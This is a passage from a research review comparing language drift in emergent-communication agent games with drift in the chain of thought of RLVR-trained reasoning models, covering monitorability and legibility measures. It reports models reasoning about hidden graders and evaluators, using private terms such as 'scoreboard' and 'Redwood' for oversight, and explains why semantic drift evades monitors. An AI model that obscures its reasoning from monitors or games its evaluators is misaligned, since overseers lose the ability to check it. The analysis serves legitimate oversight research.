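# Whether language drift in emergent-communication experiments predicts drift in the chain of thought of language models

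## The two training settings and the prediction in question

Language drift occurs when a trained system's language moves away from human usage in form, meaning or both. The best-known examples come from emergent communication, the study of how artificial agents learn to communicate when they train to solve a task together. In several experiments from around 2020, agents first learned English, then trained only for success at a shared task, and stopped using English as people do.

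Large language models now go through a broadly similar training stage. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before its final answer, and developers reward it when that answer is correct. Some traces have become strange or hard to read. This concerns AI safety researchers because people and automated monitors check traces for signs of misbehaviour. The researchers want to know whether the drift in the older experiments predicts what will happen in the newer systems or only resembles it.

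### The referential game

*Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) reviews the field and describes its best-known experiment, the referential game. A speaker sees a picture of a pencil and sends a message. A listener sees several pictures, including the pencil, and has to pick the one the speaker saw. Both agents receive a reward if the listener picks the pencil, however the message is worded.

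Brandizzi separates experiments in which agents begin with no language from those in which they start with a human language. In the first kind, the agents invent a code, and any symbol will serve for "pencil" as long as both agents treat it the same way. Drift is a concern only in the second kind, since an invented code has no human usage to move away from.

The experiment that recurs in the debate over reasoning traces comes from Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. They used about 10,000 synthetic scenes with some six human captions each, such as "Jenny is scared of the bear". Each round paired a target picture with one distractor. In the variant they call reward finetuning, training has two phases:

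1. The speaker, a small neural network, learns to caption pictures by imitating the human captions.
2. The speaker plays the game. The listener's choice yields a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and this reward adjusts the same weights that hold the speaker's English.

The speaker in this variant sees only the target picture, so it can learn how to tell the two pictures apart only from the reward. The listener is a second network, which Lazaridou and colleagues either trained alongside the speaker or trained beforehand on well-chosen human captions and then froze. If the listener keeps learning, the two networks can co-adapt, so that the listener interprets the speaker's messages better than any outsider does.

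A test with human players showed that plain English is good enough for the game. On the harder pairs of pictures, a human listener picked correctly 97% of the time when a human speaker chose a caption that told the two pictures apart, and 81% of the time when the speaker sent a true caption at random. So the artificial speaker could score well without leaving English, by choosing sentences that told the pictures apart.

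Researchers still use the two-phase design. *Factors Influencing the Emergence of Dependency Length Minimization in Neural Agent Simulations* (2026) describes agents that first learn a fixed artificial language from pairs of meanings and utterances. The speaker then trains to increase the probability that the listener assigns to the intended meaning. Drift is wanted in this study, and the language is free to change if that makes communication more successful.

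### The reasoning model

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives a trace for a word problem in which Sarah buys three notebooks at $4 each and two pens at $2 each. In the trace, the notebooks cost $12 and the pens cost $4, so the total is $16. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the submitted answer with a stored one and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The program ignores the trace, so the reward depends only on whether the final answer is 16, however clear or muddled the reasoning is.

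By then the model has already learned language elsewhere. In pretraining it learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the loss that this stage minimises as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

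where $x$ is a text of $T$ tokens from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, and $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to token $x_t$ after the tokens before it. The habits of language that a model brings out of this stage are its pretrained prior. Supervised fine-tuning then continues the training on chosen examples, for instance questions with worked solutions. Both stages push the model towards particular wordings. RLVR has no such target.

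DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is a very pure public case of reinforcement learning applied to a chain of thought. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, skipped supervised fine-tuning because the developers suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. They rewarded correct answers and a fixed layout, with the reasoning in one marked block and the answer in another. During training, the model's single-attempt accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew longer. DeepSeek-AI also reported that the model's responses were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese.

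Messages and traces are strings of discrete choices, and a reward for the outcome gives no hint of which words helped. Policy-gradient methods get around this by sampling. The system writes something, receives its reward, and shifts its weights so that well-rewarded outputs become more likely. Lazaridou and colleagues used a basic version, REINFORCE, whose loss for a message $m$ of $I$ words about pictures $u$ is

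$$L = -\,r \sum_{i=1}^{I} \log p(m_i \mid m_{<i}, u)$$

with $r$ the reward. The reward multiplies the whole sum, so the useless words in a successful message share the credit with the useful ones.

DeepSeek-AI used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to one question and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this removes the need for a "critic", an extra model that the older PPO algorithm needs for its baseline.

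In both settings, training reinforces the text that came before a success (the message in the game, the trace in the reasoning model), although nobody grades that text. This shared mechanism is the best reason to expect the results of the older experiments to carry over to reasoning models.

### Distance from human language, and what a reader can follow

Researchers often express drift as a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

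$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose that people finishing a sum write "is" half the time and "equals" half the time, while a trained model writes "is" nine times in ten. With people as $P$ and the model as $Q$, and natural logarithms, the divergence is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives about 0.37, so the order matters. A large divergence does not necessarily make a text unreadable. If the model stopped writing "equals" altogether, the first figure would be infinite, but the text would be just as easy to read.

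Sullivan and Koller define the language drift of a model $\pi$ in this way, averaged over prompts $x$:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{KL}\big(P^{(HL)}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $P^{(HL)}$ is the distribution of traces and answers in human language. The definition is useful for proofs, but nobody can compute the distribution, so experiments need a stand-in. The KL penalty that some developers add during training instead measures the model's distance from a saved copy of itself, which may itself have drifted.

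The usual stand-in is legibility, or how well a reader other than the writer can follow the text. A legibility score means little unless we know who the reader is. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) define the reader as a human with the same language skills as the person who asked the question. They use a language model to grade each trace from 0 (gibberish, or a different language from the prompt) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). Sullivan and Koller instead use three small language models as readers, show them part of a trace without the question, and measure how well they guess the answer that the trace led to. A flawless Chinese trace for an English question scores 0 on the first measure but might do quite well on the second.

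Faithfulness is a separate property. A trace is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Emmons and colleagues point out that nobody can measure this directly, because nobody can yet perfectly interpret a model's internal computation as reasoning. Monitorability is whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the trace. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) scores it by multiplying the monitor's sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) by its specificity (the share of other cases it does not flag), so a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% give a score of 0.72.

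A trace can have some of these properties without the others. An explanation in plain English can be made up after the fact, while a trace that tracks the computation exactly can still be useless to a monitor if it is written in a private code. Drift affects legibility first, and it harms monitoring only to the extent that the particular monitor can no longer follow the trace.

### The settings side by side

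The table takes the reward-finetuning experiment of Lazaridou and colleagues and the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero as representatives of their kind.

| | Referential game after language learning | Reasoning model under RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A small network trained on captions of synthetic scenes | A large language model pretrained on text in several languages, mainly English and Chinese |
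| Who writes | The speaker | The model |
| Who reads | The listener, a separate network that either learns too or stays frozen | The same model, as it goes on to write the answer |
| Is the message the only channel? | Yes: the listener has no other clue to which picture is the target | No: the model still has the question and its own internal activations |
| Cost of length | A maximum length, but no charge per word | A maximum length (32,768 tokens, later 65,536), but no charge per token; many other developers add length penalties |
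| What earns reward | The listener picks the right picture | The final answer is correct and the layout is as required |

The row on channels needs a qualification from *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that process each token through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it in again. The model therefore has to use the trace as working memory when a problem takes a long enough series of steps. But it might well solve a short problem, such as adding up Sarah's shopping, without a trace, whereas a listener who receives an empty message can only guess.

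### Three claims inside one prediction

Korbak and colleagues also make this prediction. They argue that in earlier training, nearly all the pressure on models came from data that humans had written or that someone had judged on their behalf. This is not true of outcome-based reinforcement learning, which "might no longer incentivise legibility", especially if developers scale it up a great deal. As evidence that models tuned on outcome rewards "can drift away from legible English", they cite Lazaridou and colleagues and one later paper.

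"Might" and "can" are cautious words, and readers easily take more from them than they contain. There are at least three claims here, of different strength:

- The possibility claim: traces can drift under outcome-based reinforcement learning.
- The default claim: traces will drift unless something prevents it.
- The remedy claim: what stops drift in emergent communication will stop it in reasoning training.

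Evidence for one of these claims need not support the next. A single garbled trace would establish the possibility claim if outcome-based training had caused the garbling. A proof that the reward does not constrain the wording of the trace would show that the reward does not prevent drift. Neither would show how often drift happens. Sullivan and Koller offer such a proof, and they state explicitly that RLVR permits drift but does not in itself cause it.

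The default claim needs evidence of how often pretrained models drift, across different models, tasks and amounts of training. Korbak and colleagues did not make this claim about the models of 2025. They held that humans can by default understand what those models write when a task forces them to reason in text. Emmons and colleagues used a grader to score the legibility of five reasoning models from that time, and each model averaged above 97% of the maximum on the problems it solved. These scores count against the simplest form of the default claim, but drift might still occur with more reinforcement learning than those five models had received.

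The remedy claim depends on what causes drift. If speakers in the game drift because they co-adapt with their listeners, then freezing the listener addresses the cause. A reasoning model has no separate listener, so its traces might drift for some other reason, and this remedy could not be applied. A remedy could still carry over even if the default claim is false. A strong enough penalty on distance from human text would keep a trace near English whether or not the trace would have drifted without the penalty.

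## Kinds of drift in agents' messages and in reasoning traces

How to prevent drift depends partly on the kind of drift. An agent may lose its grammar, or it may write fluent English but use "tree" to mean the ground. A fluency check would detect only the first kind.

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. Structural drift is a loss of grammar and fluency. Semantic drift is a change in what words refer to, which can occur in grammatical sentences. Pragmatic drift is a difference between how a human and the trained partner interpret a message.

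*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) had already separated structural from semantic drift, and it illustrates the difference with a message about two elephants and a lion. An agent under no constraint might send "floopy globber". If it only has to write fluent English, it might send "democracy is a political system", which has nothing to do with animals. If the message also has to match a picture, it might send "a pair of elephants and a large feline".

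### Translation with English in the middle

Lee and colleagues turned translation into a game so that they could measure drift exactly. The speaker reads a French sentence and writes an English message. The listener sees only that message and translates it into German. Both are small translation networks first trained on TED talks, the speaker from French to English and the listener from English to German, so the messages start out as English. The game then uses Multi30k, a set of 30,000 pictures with captions in French, English and German. The speaker never trains on the English captions, which the researchers used to measure how far its messages had drifted.

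The speaker's basic reward is the log-probability that the listener assigns to the correct German sentence $g$ after reading the message $m$. The listener keeps learning as well, so the pair can co-adapt. Lee and colleagues then tried two constraints, which add terms to the reward:

$$R = \log p_{B}(g \mid m) + \beta_{LM}\,\log p_{LM}(m) + \beta_{G}\,\log p_{G}(v \mid m)$$

Here $p_B$ is the listener's probability. The term with $p_{LM}$ comes from a separate language model of English and rewards messages that look like English, regardless of what they mean. The term with $p_G$ comes from a model that matches captions to pictures and rewards messages that fit the right picture $v$, which the researchers call grounding. Setting a term's weight $\beta$ to zero removes that term.

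Both outcomes are BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The English score compares the speaker's message with the human English caption, so a fall means drift. The German score measures success at the task by comparing the listener's output with the human German caption. The results for the four training conditions and two baselines are below. Where the speaker trained on a reward, they are averages over three runs.

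| Training in the game | English score (closeness to English) | German score (task success) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Listener only, speaker frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Reward alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Reward and grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Reward and language model (Wikipedia text) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Reward, language model (Wikipedia text) and grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Reward and language model (picture captions) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
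| Reward, language model (picture captions) and grounding | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Training on reward alone raised the German score by about 8 points and lowered the English score by about 15. But the listener could gain 6 of those 8 points with the speaker frozen, by getting used to captions after its training on talks, so letting the speaker change its English added only about 2 points. The constrained speakers stayed closer to English and also did better at the task, which means the drifted code was not especially good. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints help because they narrow the range of messages the speaker has to search.

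Drift affected some kinds of words more than others. On the held-out TED sentences, the speaker trained on reward alone produced "to" in 22% of the cases where the human English contained it, against 62% for the speaker with both constraints. For nouns the figures were much closer, 38% and 43%. This difference makes sense if the reward depends mainly on conveying content. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, one message began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" until it reached the length limit. The listener still wrote a German sentence about an older man. It may have relied on a convention with the speaker or guessed.

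The reward did not encourage the speaker to end its message, and it tended to repeat the same token, so Lee and colleagues had to cap each message at the length of the French sentence. Even with the cap, the speaker trained on reward alone used fewer different tokens per message than before the game (9.2 against 12.0), although it used a larger vocabulary across all its messages.

The clearest case of semantic drift was the word "punk", which one speaker used for "child" in 15 of the 35 development examples where the human caption had "child". In one of them, "a punk sitting" became a correct German sentence about a sitting child. No training example connected the two words, so the agents must have made the connection during the game. Lee and colleagues saw fewer such swaps when they added the language-model constraint, and none when they also added grounding.

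### The picture game with human listeners

In the translation game, a human caption fixes what each message should say, but nobody tested whether people could use the messages. Lazaridou and colleagues did test this in their picture game. They compared several ways of combining the game's reward with supervised English:

- In reward finetuning, the game comes after the caption training. One version adds a KL penalty for moving away from the original captioning model.
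- In multi-task learning, the speaker trains on human captions and on the game at the same time. The captions get a weight of either 0.1 or 1, against 1 for the game.
- In reranking, the captioning model stays frozen and proposes 20 captions. A second component learns from the reward which one to send. The "product of experts" version scores each caption against the pair of pictures, and can also take into account how probable the caption was. The "noisy channel" version estimates which picture a listener would choose.

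The log-probability of a message under a language model of English measures structural drift. Semantic drift is measured by the message's log-probability under a model that also sees the target picture, with word overlap with the human captions as a further check. Lower values on these measures mean more drift. Pragmatic drift is harder to measure automatically because it depends on how people interpret the message. Lazaridou and colleagues measured it by subtracting the success rate of human listeners from that of the listener that trained with the speaker.

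The table gives the results on the harder pairs of pictures, where guessing would succeed half the time.

| Speaker | Structural score | Semantic score | Trained listener | Human listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only, no game | −8.63 | −7.72 | 77% | 78% |
| Game only, no English | not measured | not measured | 98% | 50% |
| Reward finetuning | −442.00 | −279.55 | 82% | 62% |
| Reward finetuning with KL penalty | −11.75 | −10.78 | 79% | 69% |
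| Multi-task, caption weight 0.1 | −18.08 | −19.67 | 94% | 71% |
| Multi-task, caption weight 1 | −10.68 | −10.64 | 90% | 69% |
| Reranking, product of experts, without caption probability | −10.18 | −8.79 | 92% | 81% |
| Reranking, product of experts, with caption probability | −8.95 | −7.94 | 91% | 78% |
| Reranking, noisy channel | −10.02 | −8.59 | 83% | 86% |

Plain reward finetuning badly damaged the speaker's grammar. A typical message began "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. People understood this speaker less often than the one that had never played the game, although its own listener understood it slightly better. The KL penalty restored most of the grammar, but people's success rate rose only to 69%, below the 78% they achieved with the captioning model. A message can therefore score as nearly normal under a language model and still be harder for people to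 understand.

The semantic measure does not respond only to semantic drift. A message that just repeats "camping" also scores very poorly on it, because the words neither form a sentence nor describe the picture. Swapping one word in some of the messages, however, barely changes the average score. The product-of-experts speaker without caption probability sometimes used "tree" for the ground, as in "the tent is in the tree", but its average was still close to the captioning model's.

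To test whether pragmatic drift can occur on its own, Lazaridou and colleagues had the product-of-experts speaker choose only from human captions of the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. When only the component that chose the captions could learn, the trained listener picked the target 88% of the time and people 92%. When both agents could also adjust the networks that process the pictures, the trained listener rose to 96% and people fell to 88%. In one round the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the listener picked correctly. The agents may have come to use this sentence for a yellow hat, or for a picture with darker pixels. Most of the change in the gap between the listener and people came from the listener improving, so the agents' private meanings mainly added information that people could not see.

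A frozen listener cannot co-adapt with the speaker. When Lazaridou and colleagues retrained some of the speakers with their frozen listener, people's success rate rose from 69% to 75% for reward finetuning with the KL penalty, and from 81% to 86% for the product of experts without caption probability. It fell from 71% to 68% for multi-task learning with the low caption weight. Even with the frozen listener, people did slightly worse with the reward-finetuned speaker than with the plain captioning model, so co-adaptation can explain some of the drift in this game, but probably not all of it.

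### Structural and semantic drift in traces

Broken grammar is easy to find in reasoning traces. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning from an evaluation by METR, which tests the abilities of AI models. The fragment includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", with stray quotation marks in between. These lines are structural drift for any human reader, whether or not they helped the model.

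Semantic drift is harder to establish. Sullivan and Koller trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, with RLVR on school mathematics problems. One problem is to find the price of a dog's grooming after a 30% discount from $100. The trace contains "The cost of the dog is $100", then subtracts $30 and gives $70 as the cost of the grooming. Each sentence is grammatical and the answer is right, but the problem never mentions the price of the dog. In another trace, someone has 2 fewer jewels than a person with 25, "which is 2 - 25 = 23". The equation is false if read in the ordinary way, but 23 is the correct answer.

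These traces resemble "punk" in that the words or symbols have lost their normal meanings but the result is still correct. However, the model solved only about a quarter of the problems, and a weak model might simply confuse a dog with its grooming. Sullivan and Koller offer their traces as anecdotes, without a count, whereas Lee and colleagues could count how often "punk" replaced "child".

Pragmatic drift applies less directly to reasoning traces, because its measure compares a human listener with a trained one and a reasoning model has no separate listener. A human or a monitor can still take a trace to mean something other than what it means in the model's own use. The trained listener's choice showed that the agents had a private reading of "Mike has a hat", but researchers need another way to detect a private reading in a trace.

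### "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "Redwood"

The best evidence of semantic drift in a large model comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined the part of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training and aimed only to improve capabilities. OpenAI used tests from Apollo Research, which checks models for deceptive behaviour, and the two organisations are studying the results together.

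They study what they call metagaming, which is reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that lie outside the story of the task. In one test, the model fills in a private survey and must then give a copy to a safety review board. Its trace includes speculation about whether a hidden grader compares the two copies. This is metagaming because the board is part of the story but such a grader is not.

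Early in this training, the model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Over time it used them more often, and more of the uses referred to oversight or feedback outside the story. OpenAI reports this for five tests combined and describes it as a change in the terms' meaning.

The change in reference is real, but it does not always prove a change in meaning. Metagaming also became more common over the same training. In the alignment tests, the share of traces in which the model stated that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. A model that writes more about grading will use "reward" for real rewards more often, even if the word's meaning has not changed, and OpenAI's count shows this pattern for "reward" too. The use of "watchers" is also close to its ordinary English meaning of people who are watching. "Scoreboard" and "aggregator" are better candidates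 for new meanings, because a human who meant a grader would seldom choose those words. To establish new meanings as firmly as that of "punk" for "child", researchers would need passages where independent evidence establishes what the model is referring to.

"Redwood" is a more convincing case. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it noted that the model sometimes realised it was being evaluated but wrongly attributed the evaluation to other organisations, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI doubts that this was always a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In the five tests, the word appeared more often than "OpenAI". If OpenAI is right, the name of one organisation has become a general term, and METR's professional evaluators misunderstood it by reading it in the natural way. Pragmatic drift describes this kind of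 misunderstanding.

Researchers can measure drift more closely in open models. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tracked the word "wait" through the training of OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released its intermediate versions. Reasoning models often write "Wait," before they recheck a step. During reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, the word became more than twice as common. It usually appeared without the comma, and the sentences that began with it shrank from 11.8 words to 6.1 on average. The contexts in which it appeared also changed. On a measure related to KL divergence, the distribution of its uses differed from the base model's by 0.05, compared with about 0.002 between two halves of the base model's own output.

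The researchers also tested whether "wait" signals an error. They gave the model the start of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and checked whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it did so after 47.1% of the starts with an error and 19.9% of the correct ones. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. "Wait" was still a sign of an error, and a slightly better one than before, but the model also wrote it more often when nothing was wrong. A monitor calibrated on the base model's use of "wait" would therefore misinterpret the word in the trained model.

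This is a milder change than "punk" for "child", because the word kept its function. The change also depended on the training recipe, since the contexts of "wait" hardly changed when reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning in the same family of models. Each of these series comes from a single training run on English mathematics, so the results show that such a change can happen but provide little evidence of how often it does.

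### Strange traces that are not all the same kind of drift

Filler, language mixing and shorthand can all make a reasoning trace look odd. Discussions of drift often group them with changes in word meaning, though these kinds of drift affect words differently and not all of them occurred in the agent experiments.

Repeated filler is the most conspicuous kind of drift. *The unintelligibility is ours* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the o3 phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In a 2025 paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI on training models against scheming (pursuing hidden aims), Schoen and colleagues compared how often each word appeared in the traces and in ordinary web text. According to the LessWrong discussion, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as on the web. At that ratio, a word that occurs once in every ten million words on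 the web would occur six times in every thousand words of a trace.

The odd words were also more common on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, than in the tests for scheming. One participant had suspected that the published examples were rare and hand-picked, but conceded after seeing the figures that the words were very common. The participant still had doubts about the words' function. A frequency count cannot resolve those doubts, because it can show that a word such as "overshadow" is overused but not whether it has a new meaning, several meanings or none.

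The agents' repeated "table" and "camping" clearly resemble this filler, but the cause may be different. In the translation game, the speaker had no reason to stop writing. A participant in the discussion who worked on the 2025 paper attributes o3's extreme repetition almost entirely to later safety training. The traces from before that training apparently contain words with new meanings but not these long loops.

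Language mixing has no counterpart in either experiment. The speaker in the picture game had a vocabulary of 2,685 words from English captions, so it could not have switched to Chinese. Large models can mix languages, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero did. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5, according to safety documentation quoted in the LessWrong discussion. The foreign words often made sense in context, and they were more frequent when the reasoning had degenerated into loops.

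A foreign word that keeps its usual meaning does not break the grammar, and a reader who knows both languages can follow it. Sullivan and Koller question how far language mixing counts as drift, because bilingual people also switch languages in mid-conversation. Mixing still makes text harder to read for someone who knows only English, and for a monitor that handles the other language badly.

Note-like shorthand leaves out whatever the writer can fill in. One participant in the discussion compares o3's traces from before safety training to notes typed on a phone, which are clear to their owner and probably to nobody else. The speaker in the translation game also dropped small words such as "to", so its messages can look like notes, but it filled the space with repetition instead of saving it. Neither game penalized length, so neither offers a real counterpart to shorthand. Shorthand can become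 semantic drift if an abbreviation starts to refer to things that the full word never did.

New meanings for old words therefore have the closest parallel in the agent experiments. Examples are "punk" and "tree" in the agents' messages, and "Redwood" and perhaps "scoreboard" in the reasoning traces. People disagree about how typical o3 is. One participant in the discussion has read traces from many other model families, including Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, and finds nothing nearly as strange, even in models that are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning. Another replies that the developers may have trained those models to produce readable traces, in which case the traces are no evidence about what reinforcement learning does by itself. Outsiders usually cannot check whether the developers did so. The first participant reasonably objects that if undisclosed training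 can explain every readable trace, no observation of those models could count against the theory.

### Why fluent drift is harder to detect

Judging how readable a text seems is a good way to detect broken grammar, which is visible in the text itself, but a poor way to detect shifted meanings. To notice that a speaker is using "punk" to mean "child", a reader has to know what the speaker was trying to describe.

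The translation game shows that a fluency score can mislead. The speaker with only the language-model constraint wrote messages that scored slightly better as English than those of the speaker with both constraints, but were further in meaning from the human captions. Some of its fluency score came from a habit of adding quotation marks, which are common in the text used to train language models but rare in captions.

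Word counts are similarly poor at detecting common words used in new senses. They pick out "overshadow" easily, because almost nobody writes it as often as the model does. But "watchers" and "scoreboard" are ordinary words that appear in plausible sentences, and OpenAI needed extensive manual review to spot their new uses.

Current legibility tests probably miss many of these cases too. The grader that Emmons and colleagues used could give full marks to a smooth sentence about an aggregator if it assumes the word has its usual meaning. The near-perfect scores of the models they tested are therefore stronger evidence against structural drift than against semantic drift. In Sullivan and Koller's answer-guessing test, a reader that sees $100 minus $30 can guess $70 without noticing that the trace has confused a dog with its grooming.

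Human review is slow, but using a language model instead has its own risks. Kou and colleagues asked two models to judge which sentences in OLMo-3's traces really revised an earlier step, and compared their labels with human experts' on 60 sentences. By the experts' labels, revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during training. By one model's labels, they fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, although that model agreed with the experts moderately well on individual sentences. The other model's labels showed a rise, as the experts' did. This result is a reason for caution about automated judges, but 60 sentences are too few to estimate how often they fail.

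Researchers could detect semantic drift in the agent experiments because each message came with a picture or a human caption that fixed its intended meaning. Reasoning traces seldom come with such a reference. The inserted arithmetic errors are one way to provide one, since the researchers know which solutions contain a mistake before they look at how the model uses "wait". A comparable test for "scoreboard" would have to vary whether a task has a hidden grader and hold everything else fixed.

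## The argument that language drifts when only success is rewarded

The prediction that reasoning traces will drift depends on a short argument, which applies equally to the agents in the picture game and the translation game:

1. The reward depends on the text only through success at the task.
2. Many texts, readable and unreadable, succeed equally well.
3. Training moves the writer among these texts.
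4. Therefore the text moves away from human usage.

The conclusion needs one more assumption, because a writer could also drift from one readable text to another. Presumably, it is that unreadable strings of words far outnumber readable ones, so a writer that drifts without guidance will eventually produce unreadable text. How soon depends on where the writer starts and how far training moves it.

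### What the reward leaves open

In RLVR, the reward does depend on the text only through success. Lochab, Li and Zhang, whose paper is *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), write the quantity that this training maximises as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}^+(x)} \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $y$ is a response, including its trace and answer, and $\mathcal{Y}^+(x)$ is the set of responses to the prompt $x$ that the checking program accepts. The sum is the probability of a correct response. Lochab and colleagues prove that once a model gives only correct responses, training does not favor any particular distribution over them. A model that always writes the same correct solution scores 1, and so does a model that spreads its probability evenly over a thousand correct solutions.

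They were interested in the variety of mathematical solutions, but the result also applies to readability, because shifting probability from a clear solution to a garbled one with the same answer leaves $J$ unchanged. Rules about layout or maximum length, like those for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, barely affect this because they do not concern the wording inside the reasoning block.

The premise that many texts succeed equally well is less true of reasoning models than of agents that can settle on a code together. A trace has to help the model itself reach the answer, at least on problems too long to solve without one. Sullivan and Koller found that their small models could not use just any text. When they replaced each trace with one of similar length from a different question, the probability that the model gave to its original answer fell in every case they report, including by 0.69 in one Llama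 run trained with RLVR.

Traces that do help the model can still vary a lot, though. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examines whether a trace influences the model's answer and whether an outside verifier can reach the same answer from it. Rewarding outcomes alone did not ensure either property. Adding both properties to the reward improved both without reducing accuracy. So traces that were easier to verify had been available at the same accuracy, but the outcome reward did not favor them.

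Larger models can also write a strange trace without making the answer incoherent. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found that DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words before a coherent final response. Anthropic's Claude models were notably more legible. If reasoning models can differ this much, a reward that does not depend on wording cannot by itself determine how legible a trace is.

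### Three theorems on how far a model can drift

Sullivan and Koller based a proof on this indifference. They measure drift as the average KL divergence from human language to the model, taken over the trace $z$ and the final answer $y$ together. They assume that every possible pair of trace and answer has nonzero probability in human language, so drift is infinite if the model gives any pair zero probability.

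They also define training very broadly. A series of saved models counts as RLVR if the expected reward never falls from one to the next, and as supervised fine-tuning if the loss on the training examples never rises. The definitions leave out how training gets from one model to the next. With them, Sullivan and Koller prove three results:

1. Under RLVR, drift has no upper bound.
2. Under supervised fine-tuning, drift has a finite upper bound, which depends on the examples and the starting model.
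3. For any finite limit on drift under RLVR, there is a looser finite limit that allows a higher reward.

To prove that RLVR sets no bound, they take the trace that people would be least likely to write for each prompt. They then imagine a model $\pi^*$ that always writes this trace, followed by the correct answer, and blend it with the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\pi_n = \frac{1}{n+1}\,\pi_0 + \frac{n}{n+1}\,\pi^*$$

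The blend's expected reward is never lower than the starting model's, because $\pi^*$ is always right. So the step from $\pi_0$ to any $\pi_n$ counts as RLVR. As $n$ grows, the probability of every trace that $\pi^*$ doesn't produce shrinks towards zero. People do write such traces, so the divergence grows without limit.

The bound for supervised fine-tuning comes from its loss, which is high whenever the model gives low probability to the examples. The loss cannot rise above its starting value, so the model can only move a limited distance from the distribution of the examples. By assumption, that distribution is a finite distance from human language, so the two distances together limit how far the model can be from human language.

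The ceiling can be very high. It grows with the largest ratio of the probability that people give a response to the probability it has in the examples. It also depends on the examples covering every possible response, and nearly all responses have zero probability in a real file of worked solutions. One can treat the file as a sample from a broader distribution, but then a low loss on the file does not guarantee a low loss on that distribution.

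The result about reward starts from the best possible model, which always answers correctly. People sometimes answer incorrectly, so this model gives zero probability to some responses that people produce, which makes its drift infinite. Any model whose drift is kept under a finite limit must then earn less than the best possible reward. Blending in a small share of the best model raises both its reward and its drift, but the drift stays finite. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers will have to accept more and more drift if they want to keep advancing the most capable models with RLVR.

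### Readable traces with unbounded drift

That conclusion does not follow, because the proof works even if every trace is perfectly readable. Suppose that people always write the same trace for a certain problem and then give the right answer 70% of the time. A model writes exactly the same trace but gives a wrong answer with probability $e$. Its drift is

$$0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{1-e} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{e}$$

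If the model is wrong 30% of the time, as people are, its drift is zero. At an error rate of 1%, the drift is about 0.78 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and at 0.01% it is about 2.15. Each further tenfold cut in the error rate adds about 0.69, so the drift grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, even though the trace would remain easy to read throughout.

Suppose another model has the human error rate but writes gibberish instead of the human trace half the time. Its drift is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. By this measure, it has drifted less than a fully readable model that makes mistakes 1% of the time.

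The problem is that the measure combines the language of the trace with the accuracy of the answer. A standard identity for KL divergence separates them:

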